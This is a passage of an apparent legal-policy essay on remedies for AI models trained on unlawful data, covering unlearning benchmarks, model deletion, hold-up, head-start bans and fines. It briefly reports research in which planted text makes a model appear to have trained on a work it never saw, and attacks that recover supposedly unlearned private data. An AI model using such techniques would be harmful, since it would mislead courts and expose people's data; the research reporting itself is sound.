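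In a smaller version with three modules, the combined model scored 47.8 on average across 24 tasks. The base alone scored 36.9, and a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. Losing 3.7 points is a modest sacrifice for being able to remove a source, though dropping a module also removes the ability it added. But the method doesn't help if the unlawful data is in the base, and a developer can't apply it after training. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which nobody can now divide into shards.

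### Unlearning in a finished language model

Developers of existing models therefore need a method that works on finished weights. The most common ones run training partly in reverse:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L(\theta, x_F) - \eta \lambda \nabla L(\theta, x_R)$$

Here $x_F$ is a passage to be removed, $x_R$ is a passage to be kept, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the kept material. Each step trains the model to predict $x_F$ worse while protecting its performance on $x_R$. This does not reverse the original training step by step, in which each step built on the ones before it.

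Other methods train the model to refuse questions on a topic, or scramble its internal signals when the topic comes up. All of them take little computing. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article, cites a 2023 experiment that suppressed a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books in about one hour on a single graphics processor. Training the model had taken 184,000 processor-hours.

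These methods come with no proof that they remove the data's influence, so researchers test them by questioning the model. Two influential benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, date from 2024. TOFU trains a model on facts about invented authors, has it unlearn some of them, and compares the result with a model that never saw those facts. MUSE uses Harry Potter books and BBC news. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), it checks six things, including whether the model still recites the text, whether it still answers questions about it, and how well it does everything else.

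Newer tests are harder to pass. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, had a model with 3 billion weights unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They asked for each fact directly, then in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event), then without naming the event, wording each question many ways. A fact counted as forgotten only if no question drew it out.

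| Method | Facts recalled, direct questions | Facts recalled, all questions | Score on knowledge to be kept | Facts recalled, all questions, after training on better examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 51.1 | 100% |
| Reverse training, as in the formula | 0% | 16% | 23.8 | 4% |
| NPO, which treats the text as an unwanted answer | 16% | 96% | 40.8 | 12% |
| RMU, which scrambles internal signals | 4% | 100% | 46.9 | 100% |
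| JensUn++, which trains refusals | 0% | 4% | 47.1 | 0% |

RMU looked almost perfect on direct questions but had removed nothing. Reverse training removed most of the facts but more than halved the model's score on knowledge it should have kept. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues designed, did best, and with better training examples it lost almost no other knowledge (50.5 against 51.1). This is real progress, but removing 25 facts about one event is very different from removing half a million books, and a model trained to refuse may still hold the facts.

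Tests on larger models found similar trade-offs. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on the material to be forgotten from 49.8 to 26.9, but also cut its score on the material to be kept from 50.2 to 34.4. A gentler method did no measurable damage but lowered the score on the material to be forgotten by only 2 points. *ShadowBench* (November 2026) tested indirect associations with a removed subject. In one 8-billion-weight model, direct recall fell, but a measure of the associations stayed at or above about 90% of its original level. In another, the associations largely disappeared, but accuracy on a control test fell from 100% to 52% or lower.

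*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares seven methods on TOFU across three families of models. Only UNLEARN, which the same research team developed, met the forgetting standard while keeping general ability close to the original model's. TOFU's facts are invented and added late in training, so they are probably easier to remove than a novel whose plot appears all over the web.

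### What remains recoverable

Questioning a model shows what it reveals in ordinary use, but a regulator, or a thief with a copy of the weights, can look further. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the postcodes, blood types and other details of 400 invented people, then applied standard unlearning methods. When asked for a postcode, the model typically produced nonsense. With access to the model's internal scores, the researchers still used a simple procedure to recover up to 97% of the postcodes from one unlearned model without retraining it.

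Methods that only change the model's instructions or adjust its answers are even weaker, because they leave the original weights in place. Bogen and colleagues also cite research in which a model regained an ability it had supposedly lost after further training on unrelated, harmless material. A customer that fine-tunes the model for its own business could therefore accidentally undo the unlearning.

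Unlearning can expose the people it is meant to protect. Hutson and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which an attacker could sometimes more accurately identify whose data the developer had removed by comparing the model before and after unlearning than by using the original model alone.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (January 2026) concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Later results support this. This matters to a court because a model can pass a question-and-answer test of whether it has forgotten the disputed material and still contain most of it.

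### Removal, suppression and legal duty

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from failing to distinguish between removing training data, suppressing a model's outputs, and meeting a legal duty. Whether removal or suppression satisfies a legal duty depends on the particular law.

Removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar output, as the Spiderman example showed. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on openly licensed pictures, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are people's personal photos of him. Suppressing a model's output doesn't remove the data from the model either, as the recovered postcodes show.

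The law can require either removing the data or suppressing what the model says about it. If a person never agreed to the use of their data, the relevant remedy is to remove it, and blocking the model from mentioning them may be irrelevant. For search engines, however, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google could hide results about a person in the EU versions of its search engine, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect courts in some areas to accept reasonable efforts at suppression, and they doubt that the technology will improve much soon.

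### Output filters

An output filter, which blocks forbidden answers before the user sees them, is the cheapest remedy and can work well when the complaint is about the answers. In the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the two sides agreed at the start of 2025 that Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against reproducing the lyrics and apply them to new models. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics, and the judge later refused to ban such training while the case continued.

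An output filter will miss some copies and block some lawful parodies, because copyright covers works that are "substantially similar" to the original and no program can apply that test reliably. To recognise a protected work, the filter also needs some information about it, so the firm has to keep part of what it is supposed to have removed. And a developer that has published its model's weights can't make anyone else run the filter.

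Even a perfect filter does not remove the gain from unlawful training. In the worked example, the developer that trained on pirated material was $78 million better off than if it had bought licences. Customers paid for the model's better writing, not for recitations of pirated novels. If the only order is to block those recitations, the developer keeps nearly the whole $78 million even if it is certain to be caught. The filter also does not remove the copy in the weights, if a court finds one there, as the Munich court did with the song lyrics.

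Hutson and colleagues reach the same conclusion for privacy law. They argue that filters and trained refusals can satisfy an order about outputs but not a duty to erase, and that a consent order relying on them should make this clear.

### Does removal after the fact cure the wrong?

Supporters of unlearning argue that retraining a model is expensive and can disrupt its users. Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud business, point out that the new model may behave differently enough to break the systems customers have built on the old one. They report methods that remove an item from an image classifier for as little as 0.3% of the cost of retraining. Hutson and colleagues cite that figure in arguing that regulators could fit the remedy to the violation, for example by removing one person's data without punishing everyone who uses the model. But the figure isn't evidence about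 an ordinary chatbot, because the developers had divided the classifiers into parts in advance, and error rates rose as the cost of removal fell.

More usefully, Hutson and colleagues propose that an order could require the firm to remove the data if that is feasible and to delete the model if it isn't. Ring's order instead excused deletion where it was infeasible. Under the proposed wording, a developer that expects legal trouble has a reason to train its model in separable parts, because otherwise it could lose the whole model. Hutson and colleagues would also extend the duty to later models built from the tainted one.

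Utsunomiya and colleagues reject unlearning as a cure, even if the unlearned model gives exactly the same answers as one retrained without the data. The developer has still made unlawful copies, avoided the cost of licences and reached the market sooner.

This is a strong argument about liability for past copying, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the model. A court can make a developer pay for copying in 2024 and still let a properly cleaned model stay in service in 2026. If the unlearning is exact, the cleaned model is one the developer could have built lawfully, so destroying it would need another justification, such as deterrence.

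Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that the developer go back to a checkpoint from before it used the unlawful source and retrain from there. But developers usually shuffle their data, so a large pirated collection is likely to appear in the first hours of training, leaving no useful earlier checkpoint. Rolling back works only if the developer kept doubtful sources apart and used them late. Sharding has a similar requirement.

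The two sides also disagree about synthetic data. Achille and colleagues suggest a "clean room", in which one model trains on the original data and generates a synthetic dataset that keeps its general patterns but avoids close copies. The developer then trains its product only on the synthetic data. In their trial, a flower recognition model trained this way was 52% accurate, against 96% with the real photos. Chatbots trained on other models' answers have since done far better, which makes the idea more practical and more troubling. Mukherjee and Chang think such a pipeline could be copyright laundering.

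### Which wrongs could unlearning remedy?

Exact unlearning suits cases where a firm collected data lawfully and then kept it too long, or where someone withdraws consent. One person's data adds almost nothing to a large model, so the firm gains little by having used it, and the person mainly wants it removed. Retraining one shard removes it, which also fits the EDPB's view that erasing a whole model is a fallback. Approximate unlearning is much harder to accept as erasure as long as auditors can recover most of the data, though it may reduce leaks until the next full retraining.

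Removal also suits data whose licence expires or forbids commercial use, if the developer kept that data in a separate module. If the training was lawful and only some answers infringe, a filter may be enough, provided the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

Neither is enough when a firm takes a large and valuable collection it had no right to. Suppose the developer in the worked example trained in modules and is caught in month 12. It drops the pirated module, buys the licences for $30 million and earns $8 million a month for the remaining year, as an honest firm would have done from the start. Its total is $186 million, $24 million more than the honest firm's $162 million, even though the unlearning was exact and the developer was certain to be caught.

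## Can the threat of deletion be abused, and when is it out of proportion?

Model deletion can take far more from a developer than it gained from unlawful training, while unlearning can leave it with much of that gain. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful file is enough to require a model's deletion. He argues that the rule can punish a firm far out of proportion to the wrong, and that people with minor claims could use the threat of deletion to extract large payments.

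### Profit from the wrong and the value of the whole model

FTC officials have defended model deletion by comparing it to disgorgement, so Wilf-Townsend starts with the limits on disgorgement. The claimant must provide enough evidence to reasonably approximate the profit attributable to the wrong, and courts exclude gains too remote from it. The Supreme Court applied similar limits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

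Deletion has no such limits, so it takes about as much from a company as disgorgement would only if the unlawful data supplied most of the model's value. Wilf-Townsend thinks it plausibly did in the FTC's cases. Everalbum mixed its users' photos with public collections, but any competitor could get those, so most of the commercial value probably came from its users' photos.

For a large language model, the two amounts can be wildly different. Shakespeare's complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's share is

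$$\frac{1.18 \text{ million}}{13 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.000009\%$$

Suppose it had been unlawful to train on Shakespeare's plays and poems, and the model was worth $1 billion. If every token contributed equally to that value, the plays and poems would account for about $91 of it, but deleting the model would destroy the full $1 billion.

Tokens do not contribute equally. If Shakespeare's were worth a thousand times the average, his share would still be only $91,000. But a small dataset can sometimes supply most of a product's value. Lee gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Casetext built by fine-tuning GPT-4 on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny fraction of the model's training data, yet they are probably why lawyers pay for it. If Casetext had obtained them unlawfully, deleting the fine-tuned version could be fair.

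Deterrence can justify taking more than the attributable profit, since enforcers do not catch everyone. But a $1 billion penalty for a $91 gain would be right only if the chance of detection were about one in 11 million. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may have to be some multiple of the harm, but objects to a rule that sets no limit on the multiple.

### What would the developer have had without the data?

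Lee reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would have happened without the wrong. The FTC's wording implies that the developer would have had no model, which is fair if the developer could not have built the model without the unlawful data. But OpenAI could have trained an almost identical GPT-4 without Shakespeare, so the fair comparison is with that model.

Courts do not accept every claim about what a defendant could have done lawfully instead. Lee points out that a wrongdoer who profited from someone else's money cannot keep the profit by arguing that they could have invested their own. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that it would have trained on other text, but probably could not argue that the piracy made no difference because it could have bought licences for the same novels.

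In the worked example, a judge would put the developer's gain at $240 million assuming it would otherwise have had no model, and at $78 million assuming it would have built the lawful model.

### A building over the boundary

Property law has long dealt with valuable things built partly on another person's rights. When a building extends onto a neighbour's land, courts can order the owner to remove the encroaching part, but they usually refuse if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder did not know the building crossed the boundary. The builder then pays for the strip of land. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's timber and makes something valuable from it can often keep the result and pay only for the timber.

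Wilf-Townsend sees a parallel with a developer that unknowingly trained an expensive model on a small, unimportant batch of unlawful data. If the model will do the data's owner little further harm, he would leave it in service and make the developer pay.

The comparison with building over a property line does not help a developer that knew what it was doing. One that downloads millions of books from a site known for piracy resembles a builder who saw the boundary and built over it anyway, and courts are much more willing to take property from a knowing wrongdoer. Even innocent builders start at a disadvantage. A Colorado appeals court said in 2010 that removal was the preferred remedy for a continuing trespass.

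From these rules Wilf-Townsend derives a test for judges and agencies:

1. Roughly estimate the value of the model and the share of it that comes from the unlawful data. If that share is most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate.
2. If it is not, consider how culpable the developer was. Repeated, knowing violations can justify deletion even where it is disproportionate in money terms. He cites Amazon, which, according to the FTC, discovered several times that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data and did not fix the problem.
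3. Compare the harm to the claimant if the model survives with the harm to the developer if it does not, and consider everyone else whom the decision affects. A model that reveals private information may hurt many people besides the claimant, while one with medical uses may help many.
4. Ask whether something less drastic would work, such as an output filter, further training or a compulsory licence. Under the licence, the developer could owe a fee each time the model produced something close enough to the protected work.

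Kaminski objects in Jotwell that estimating the data's share of a model's value could undo a main advantage of model deletion, which is that nobody has to set a price. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. For example, John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* clearly supplied very little of GPT-4's value, while Facebook data clearly supplied most of the value of Cambridge Analytica's models.

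The estimate is hardest for large pirated collections, which matter most. At 100,000 tokens per book, the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would come to about 48 billion tokens, or 0.37% of a training set of 13 trillion. But research on data valuation has found that books, among other material, contribute far more than their volume suggests. Two honest experts could easily disagree tenfold about the share. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each source contributed to a model, might eventually narrow that disagreement. Frazier and Lee discuss it among the alternatives to deletion.

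### A $5,000 harm and a $20 million threat

Hold-up means extracting a payment far above the harm suffered by threatening a much larger loss. Suppose a developer has a model worth $1 billion and trained it on an essay without permission, which cost the essay's author $5,000. The author sues and has a 2% chance of obtaining an order to delete the model. The developer's expected loss from that order is

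$$0.02 \times \$1 \text{ billion} = \$20 \text{ million}$$

A developer that cares only about the average outcome would pay up to $20 million, or 4,000 times the harm, to end the case, plus any legal costs it would save. The essay's author gains nothing if the model is destroyed, but the threat is still credible because an author who won the order could take payment from the developer not to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend thinks such bargaining is reasonable where most of the model's value comes from the claimant's data, but here the author would be paid for value that came from everybody else's data.

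The 2% chance is an assumption, and the real one may be much lower, since judges can refuse to order destruction. But the threat is worth more than the harm unless the author's chance of getting a destruction order is below one in 200,000. At one in 10,000, the threat would still be worth $100,000.

The threat also depends on how much the developer would lose. If it could retrain without the essay at a cost of $100 million in computing and lost sales, the threat falls to $2 million. If it had trained the model in separable parts and the court let it rebuild one of them for $4 million, the threat falls to $80,000. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to hold-up by training in separable parts, but it has to choose that design before it starts.

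Paying one claimant does not stop the next. If 100 claimants each had a separate 2% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending copyright suits over generative AI. The suits depend largely on the same legal questions, so their outcomes are far from independent. Not all of them seek destruction. Under Lemley and Cooper's functional test, a famous novelist might be able to threaten destruction on the ground that the weights are an infringing copy, but the author of an obscure essay usually could not.

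Hold-up of this kind has happened with patents. In March 2006 Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, paid $612.5 million to NTP, a patent-holding company, while a judge was considering an order that could have shut down most BlackBerry service in the United States. A jury had earlier set damages at about $23 million. The settlement also covered future use, so hold-up does not explain the whole difference. There is no public record of anyone extracting a payment by threatening model deletion.

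### Planted works, recruited clients and rivals

Strategic exposure means deliberately placing one's own protected data where a developer will take it, to gain a legal claim. The best-documented example involves a search engine. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (2006), a lawyer named Blake Field wrote 51 works in three days in January 2004 and registered each copyright separately. He then put the works on a free website and invited search engines' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to visit it.

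Field knew that Google gave its users links to stored copies of the pages it had crawled, and that a short tag in a page's code would prevent this, but he chose to leave the tag out. When Google stored and linked to his pages as he expected, he sued for $2.55 million in statutory damages, or $50,000 per work, and claimed no actual loss. Google removed the links as soon as it learned of the suit. The judge found that Field had "decided to manufacture a claim" and ruled for Google on every ground.

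Nobody is known to have done the same to get an AI model deleted. The idea is plausible, because AI developers also collect pages automatically and the threat could be much larger than $2.55 million. In laboratory tests, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedParrot*, showed that planted text can make a model appear to have trained on a work it never saw, and they suggest that copyright trolls might exploit this. Planting text is not always abusive, since it can also help detect unauthorised training, as with the "copyright traps" described in Imperial College London's *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*.

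People could also plant their own personal data and then complain to a privacy regulator, though this too is only a prediction. It would probably earn them less, because the regulator chooses the remedy and any fine goes to the state.

Some companies buy up legal claims for leverage. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against broad copyright liability, says an industry of copyright trolls exploits the fear of high, unpredictable statutory penalties, which leads many defendants to settle. From 2010 a company called Righthaven acquired rights to newspaper articles and sued more than 200 websites and bloggers for reposting them. It often demanded the defendant's web address as well as damages, so a blogger could lose an entire site over one article. Judges rejected that demand because copyright law provides no such remedy. Courts also dismissed cases because the newspapers had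 in substance given Righthaven only a right to sue.

In the Anthropic case, a law firm called ClaimsHero recruited authors instead of buying their rights. It contrasted the settlement's $3,000 per work with the legal maximum of $150,000 and offered to take authors out of the settlement. Writer Beware's *Deadline Approaching to File a Claim in the Anthropic Settlement* (2026) explains the firm's strategy of filing many individual claims at once, which pressures a defendant much as a class action does. According to Publishers Weekly, Judge Alsup called the campaign "a fraud of immense proportions" because authors might not realise that signing up meant leaving the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams 'Hold-Up Artist' in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025) reports that he ordered the firm to warn authors that they could end up with nothing.

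ClaimsHero changed its advertising and kept looking for clients. Writer Beware reports that six authors ClaimsHero had recruited, including the journalist John Carreyrou, filed their own suit in December 2025. ClaimsHero's recruiting is a documented attempt to collect claims for leverage, but the leverage came from statutory damages, not the threat of deletion. The authors may also have good claims, and they do not abuse the law by seeking more than $3,000 for a pirated book.

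Rivals have the most to gain from a competitor's loss. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. This was not abuse, since the claim was genuine, as the appeals court confirmed in 2026, but it shows that a rival can close years before any court decides on a remedy. We can only predict whether firms will bring weak complaints about training data to threaten a competitor's model.

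### Can courts stop opportunists?

Field lost partly because the judge found that he had given Google an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. According to Stanford CIS (2006), the judge reasoned that Field had consciously decided to let Google use the pages. The judge also held that Field could not encourage Google to rely on his silence and then sue it for doing so.

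An AI developer could make the same argument against anyone who knew what its crawler was for and deliberately let it in. The argument would not work against someone who posted an essay in 2012, before chatbots existed, or against an author whose work other people uploaded. Butterick, in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"*, points out that pirate sites link to several copies of his own book. Field also never claimed that Google's crawler infringed by collecting his pages, the act at issue in most AI cases. He admitted his plan under questioning, and a more careful claimant would avoid doing so.

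A judge can also refuse discretionary relief, such as deletion, to a claimant with "unclean hands", meaning one who has behaved improperly in the matter at issue. This rule works well against claimants who plant works, because the judge could refuse deletion and still allow damages for any real loss. It would not stop someone who collects genuine claims, even out of greed. A developer that downloaded a pirate library is also in a weak position to object to a claimant's conduct.

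Failure to mitigate is a weaker defence. It reduces damages when the victim could reasonably have avoided part of the loss, for instance by blocking a crawler. Several American courts have refused to apply it to copyright owners who claim only statutory damages. It also has little effect on a threat of deletion, because the threat does not depend on the size of the owner's loss.

Class actions reduce hold-up by settling thousands of claims at one price. But members who claim money can usually leave the class, and owners with strong claims have the most reason to do so. Weld (2025), in *Anthropic Judge Says Deal Notices Downplay Opt-Out Avenue*, reports that Alsup ordered changes to the Anthropic notices because they did not give leaving "equal dignity" with filing a claim. American rules allow a compulsory class when its members seek only an injunction. A court could in principle use one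 to decide on deletion once for all owners and leave their claims for money to separate suits. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI model.

The surest way to end private hold-up is to let only public enforcers seek deletion. Wilf-Townsend thinks an agency might plausibly consider the public interest, which a private claimant has no reason to do. But he notes that an agency can't easily bargain to save a valuable model. If it accepted money to leave the model running, it would be selling permission to profit from breaking the law, and it doesn't know how much keeping the model would harm the victims. The remedy would also depend on the agency's willingness to use it. FTC Commissioner Meador counts deletion among the "more extreme measures", so if only the FTC could seek deletion, the remedy would hardly be used in America at present.

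### Developers and customers who did nothing wrong

A developer may buy a dataset from a supplier that collected it unlawfully and lied about it. If a court then orders the model trained on that data deleted, the developer loses everything it spent on training, while the supplier loses nothing because it never owned a model. Lee argues that this defeats the purpose of disgorgement, which is to take away the wrongdoer's gain. American law ordinarily limits an innocent person who benefited from someone else's wrong to the smallest available measure of liability.

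If developers could always keep a model built on a supplier's false assurances, they would have reason to buy from dubious suppliers and ask few questions. To address this, Wilf-Townsend's test has the judge consider whether the developer had reason to doubt the data. The judge must still decide how much checking is enough when a dataset has billions of entries.

Customers, by contrast, can't inspect the training data at all. Lee writes that unrelated businesses increasingly depend on a few general-purpose models from a few large companies. One shop's security camera may send its pictures through several firms' models before a clerk receives an alert. If a court ordered a widely used model deleted over a dispute about novels, a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's translation service could stop working on the same day.

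The damage to customers would vary a lot. A business that only sends questions to a chatbot can often change suppliers quickly, while one that has fine-tuned the model on its own records might have to repeat months of work. A judge could give customers time to switch, but the developer would keep earning from the model in the meantime.

### Small claims and large offenders

Hutson and Winters (2022) defend the remedy's bluntness in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*. They admit that an out-of-date privacy policy could taint a model and that losing a central model could effectively close a company. They think this severity is why the remedy works, since a firm that could lose all its AI products has a strong reason to find out where its data came from. The usual objection is over-deterrence, meaning that firms may also avoid data they are entitled to use.

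Proportionality can fail as a test when judges assess one claimant at a time. GPT-4's reported training data is 11 million times as long as Shakespeare's complete works. If a developer took all of it without permission, equally from 11 million authors, each author's share would be about 0.000009%, and no single author could show that deletion was proportionate. Wilf-Townsend recognises the problem and suggests combining such claims in one lawsuit. He also says deletion might be justified if developers violated the copyright in huge portions of their training data.

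A developer can also make deletion look disproportionate by expanding its training set and its business. Those 48 billion tokens of pirated books would make up 10% of a training set of 480 billion tokens, but only 0.37% of one of 13 trillion. Adding lawful text reduces the unlawful share even if all the pirated books stay in the set. Spending more on training and signing up more customers increases the hardship that deletion would cause. The developer can also publish the weights, so that deleting its own copy would do little to stop the harm.

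A test that weighs only money and hardship would therefore tend to spare the largest offenders. A start-up with one model trained on a stolen dataset could lose its whole business, while a large company that copied the same dataset would pay damages and keep operating. The FTC's treatment of Cambridge Analytica and Facebook in 2019 fits this pattern.

The culpability step in Wilf-Townsend's test can prevent this if judges give it enough weight. Judges could also measure the share using all the unlawful data in the model, whoever owns it, so that a developer could not benefit from having done a small wrong to each of millions of people. The essay's author would still have almost no chance of winning deletion against a careful developer, but the chance would be higher against one that knowingly built its model on pirated books, and the payments could be large.

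### Giving the model to the public

Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects to deletion because it destroys something useful. He observes that the Securities and Exchange Commission does not burn the insider-trading profits it recovers. He would instead make firms hand over their models and supporting materials to nonprofit organisations and government agencies, or release them to the public. Researchers, students and competitors could then use them. The offending firm could too, but would lose its advantage.

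Straub thinks releasing the model might deter firms more than deleting it. After a deletion, engineers can use what they remember to build another model and recover the firm's lead, which is harder if every competitor has the old one. Release would also spare customers the loss of the model, and it would prevent a foreign company with a surviving copy from being the only one able to use it.

Releasing a model to the public is a poor remedy for some violations. Straub would remove personal data first and generally allow a model's release even where its training data had to stay private. But a model can contain personal details and long passages of books, and existing methods of removing them from large models are unreliable. If a novelist's book is in the weights, release would turn one unlawful copy into thousands that nobody could recall. People whose faces were used without their consent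 would probably not feel better if everyone could use the resulting model. Straub accepts deletion for models with no public benefit, but people who never consented have the same objection to a model that benefits the public.

Forcing a firm to give its property to competitors would have an even less certain legal basis than deletion, because it would be harder to present as merely stopping a wrong. The penalty would still be all or nothing, so a developer could lose its exclusive rights to a billion-dollar model over one unlawfully used essay. A firm that had already published its weights, as DeepSeek has, would lose almost nothing.

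Releasing a model instead of deleting it would also give rivals more reason to file complaints, because they would gain the model as well as some of its customers.

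## Which combination of remedies is hardest to game?

A firm that expects a deletion order can replace or distil the model first, and a claimant can use the threat of the order to demand money. A fine avoids both problems, but it leaves a harmful model running and takes nothing from a firm with no cash.

The table scores nine remedies on five questions. Does the remedy still leave the firm worse off when the order comes late? Does it still work if the firm has distilled the model? Does it prevent claimants from threatening the firm with harm out of proportion to their loss? Can an outsider check compliance? Does it spare people who did nothing wrong? The scores are judgements, and the wording of an order could change several of them.

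| Remedy | Works late | Survives distillation | Resists hold-up | Checkable | Spares third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion alone | No, the weights keep what they learned | No | Yes, the firm loses little | Partly, the firm may hide copies | Yes |
| Fixed fine | Yes, if the firm can pay | Yes | Yes, the state collects it | Yes | Yes |
| Payment of the gain | Yes, if the firm can pay | Yes, if the court counts the successor's profit | Yes, the gain sets a limit | Partly, experts must estimate the gain | Yes |
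| Model deletion | No, the model may be obsolete | No | No, a small claim threatens the whole model | Partly, the firm may hide copies | No, customers lose the model |
| Deletion reaching successors | Partly, if a successor is still on sale | Partly, if anyone can detect it | No, the threat covers more products | No, distillation leaves little trace | No, more customers lose out |
| Head-start injunction | Yes, if it covers the whole product | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, the ban ends | Yes, sales are visible | Partly, customers wait |
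| Continuing royalty | Partly, it takes only from future sales | Partly, if it covers successors | Yes, if the court sets the rate | Partly, the firm counts its own sales | Yes |
| Company equity | Yes, if the company is worth something | Yes, it covers every model | Partly, the parties bargain over the share | Yes | Partly, other investors lose value |
| Exclusion from a market | Yes, if the firm still sells there | Yes | No, if private claimants can seek it | Yes, for open sales | No |

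Remedies that target a particular model file work poorly once the firm has stopped using that file. A $50 million fine costs the same whichever model the firm now sells, and a product ban covers every model that could run the product. But these remedies work only if the firm has the cash to pay the fine or customers to lose from the ban.

A continuing royalty is mild, but it is hard to measure. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court charging a fee for each infringing answer must decide whether an answer 80% or 90% identical to the protected text counts. Charging a share of revenue is simpler, but somebody must then decide how much of the revenue came from the data. Equity, as in Clearview's settlement, suits a firm without cash, but it conflicts with deletion because shares in a start-up that has just destroyed its only model are worth very little.

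### How long should a ban last?

Trade secret cases show how courts set the length of a head-start injunction. The Ninth Circuit's *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd* (1991) concerned curly french fries. Lamb-Weston began developing a spiral blade and a water-feed system in 1986. McCain started in 1989, hired the contractor who was making Lamb-Weston's blades, and was producing curly fries by December 1990. In March 1991 a magistrate judge banned McCain from selling them anywhere in the world for eight months.

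McCain replied that it had gained at most one year, beginning on 19 April 1990, so the ban should end on 19 April 1991, about three weeks after the ban started. The appeals court upheld all eight months. It held that a ban should last as long as the defendant would have needed to develop the product lawfully. The same rule appears in *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc* (1974), where the trial court had barred Head from using one of K-2's secrets for two years and another for one. A court could likewise set a ban of a different length for each unlawful dataset.

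*General Electric Co. v. Sung* (1994), a federal district court ruling in Massachusetts, comes closer to the problem of AI engineers who remember what they learned. Chien-Min Sung left General Electric (GE) with documents on making industrial diamonds, and in 1988 he agreed to pass the technology to a Korean company, Iljin. By 1990 Iljin could make diamonds tough enough for saw blades, while GE and its few rivals had needed more than 20 years to do so. A jury found that Iljin had misappropriated 487 pages of secrets.

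The judge banned Iljin from making saw-grade diamonds for seven years, rather than only forbidding it to use those pages. He thought the narrower order would achieve little, because courts can't rely on a firm to "unlearn" a secret on which its whole process depends. The ban ran from the date of the order, not the date of the theft, so the years of litigation did not shorten it.

A similar order could ban a firm from selling any face recognition product for as long as it would have needed to collect photos lawfully. The ban would cover a distilled successor and a model that the same engineers rebuilt from memory, and nobody would have to prove where either came from. Suppose the developer in the worked example saved six months by using pirated data. A six-month ban in month 18 would cost it $60 million, the same amount the old model would still have earned. If the developer has already moved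 half of that value into a successor, deletion alone would cost it $30 million, but the ban would still cost $60 million. In month 30, when the old model is worthless, a ban would still cost whatever the successor earns in six months.

The head start is difficult to measure. The judge in the Lamb-Weston case never explained how he arrived at eight months. In their case, GE asked for ten years and Iljin offered three. In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation* (2010), the Western District of Missouri refused a five-year ban on repairing compressor cases, partly because Rolls-Royce had not shown that the ban was needed.

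Most judges avoid the calculation. Oswald (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*, examined 53 federal cases that ended in a permanent injunction on the merits between 2009 and 2022. In 42 cases the injunction had no stated length, and in the other 11 it averaged just under two and a half years. The parties seldom argued about duration, and only six courts mentioned that the defendant could later ask to have the ban lifted. An open-ended ban on an AI product would be much harsher than the head-start rule is meant to be, and would give claimants more leverage.

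The calculation also depends on how quickly competitors catch up. The Ninth Circuit noted that, under the commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a ban is inappropriate once an honest competitor has done so. In AI that may take only months, so a developer could argue in month 18 that it no longer has a head start. Half the cases in Oswald's initial search took more than 791 days to close, longer than the 24-month life of the model in the example.

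### What a fine must add to deletion

By month 18 that model has $60 million of earnings left. The developer gained $78 million by training on pirated material and had an even chance of getting caught, so it must stand to lose $156 million. Deletion takes $60 million, and a fine has to take the other $96 million. If the firm retains half the model's remaining value, deletion takes only $30 million and the fine has to rise to $126 million. In general, the fine *F* must satisfy

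$$F \ge \frac{g}{p} - (1-r)R$$

where *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection, *R* the model's remaining earnings and *r* the share the firm retains. Adding the six-month ban on the whole product brings the fine back down to $96 million, because the firm can't sell the successor either. The ban and the deletion overlap, so a court should not count the same $60 million twice.

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows because enforcers see only the violations they find. The last column of the table shows what the offence pays on average if the enforcer assumes a 50% chance of detection, deletes the model in month 18 and fines the firm $96 million.

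| True chance of detection | Fine needed with full deletion | Fine needed if the firm retains half | Average profit from the offence if the fine is $96 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18 million | $48 million | −$78 million |
| 75% | $44 million | $74 million | −$39 million |
| 50% | $96 million | $126 million | 0 |
| 25% | $252 million | $282 million | $39 million |
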